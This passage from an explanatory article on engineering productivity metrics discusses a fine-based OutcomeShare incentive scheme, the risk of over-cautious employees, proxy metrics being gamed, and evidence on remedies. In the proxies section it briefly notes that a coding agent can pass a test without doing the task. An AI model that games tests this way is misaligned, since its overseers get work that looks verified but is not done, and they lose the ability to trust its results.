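| Economise | OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $275 |

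Economising alone increased the company's losses, because employees delivered about four times as much work with the same share of defects. OutcomeShare removed about 95% of those defects, but also half of the correct deliveries. The profit is uncertain, since the interval includes losses.

The fine may make employees too cautious. Suppose a correct repair is worth $1,000 to the company and earns the engineer a $200 bonus, and a wrong one does the same $2,000 of damage. If the engineer is 80% sure that a repair is correct, the company gains $400 on average from receiving it (0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $2,000). But the engineer expects to lose $240 (0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $2,000) and so will hold it back. The engineer would have to be 91% sure to deliver a repair, whereas the company should want any that is more than 67% likely to be correct. This would matter most for hard tasks, where confidence is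 low and a repair may be badly needed.

Nobody has tried the scheme on real employees. The researchers assumed both the value of each task and how accurately employees could judge the work. When they told simulated employees about fines of different sizes, larger fines did not consistently lead to fewer defects.

### Outcomes are proxies too

All these replacements are also proxies, which is the main objection to them. Under OutcomeShare, work is "verified" when it passes a test, but a coding agent can pass a test without doing the task. Someone also has to decide what the task was worth. A deployment shows only that software reached users, not that they wanted it. Even revenue depends on prices, competitors and the sales team, and often arrives long after the engineer's work.

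Rewarding people for a better score on a proxy metric can do more damage than an inaccurate report. In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, an interview that the measurement vendor DX paid for, the programmer Kent Beck says "people degrade the system to produce the number". DX's chief executive, Abi Noda, agrees and says the company specifies that nobody should count code changes per engineer.

If a company refused to measure, however, its managers would still choose whom to promote and which tools to buy, and they would rely more on impressions and on whoever argues best. Impressions can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first trial. According to DX's report on the panel, Forsgren said that "some data is better than no data". Another SPACE author, Thomas Zimmermann, argued that measuring several dimensions makes it harder to play politics with the results, because the dimensions often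 point in different directions.

The reply is a convincing case for collecting data, but not for attaching rewards to it. A manager who sees a low count can ask about it and judge the answer. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that judgement and measurement can support each other. A company that promises a bonus based on a manager's judgement can break the promise, because no outsider can check the judgement. Better objective measures can make the working relationship more valuable, which gives the company more reason to keep its word.

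### Evidence that the remedies work

The best direct evidence on using several measures comes from Choi and colleagues' experiments on surrogation, which studied managers' decisions, not software teams. For gaming, Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and mentoring. This shows that a company can adopt such a system, but they report no results. Conaway says the data company Starburst judges its use of AI by DORA's measures and incident resolution times, but doesn't say what Starburst found.

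Meta's decision to stop using token counts in evaluations would have been a better test if the company had made the change team by team in random order. It could then have compared teams with the same agent but different rules, and learned how much of the token use was padding.
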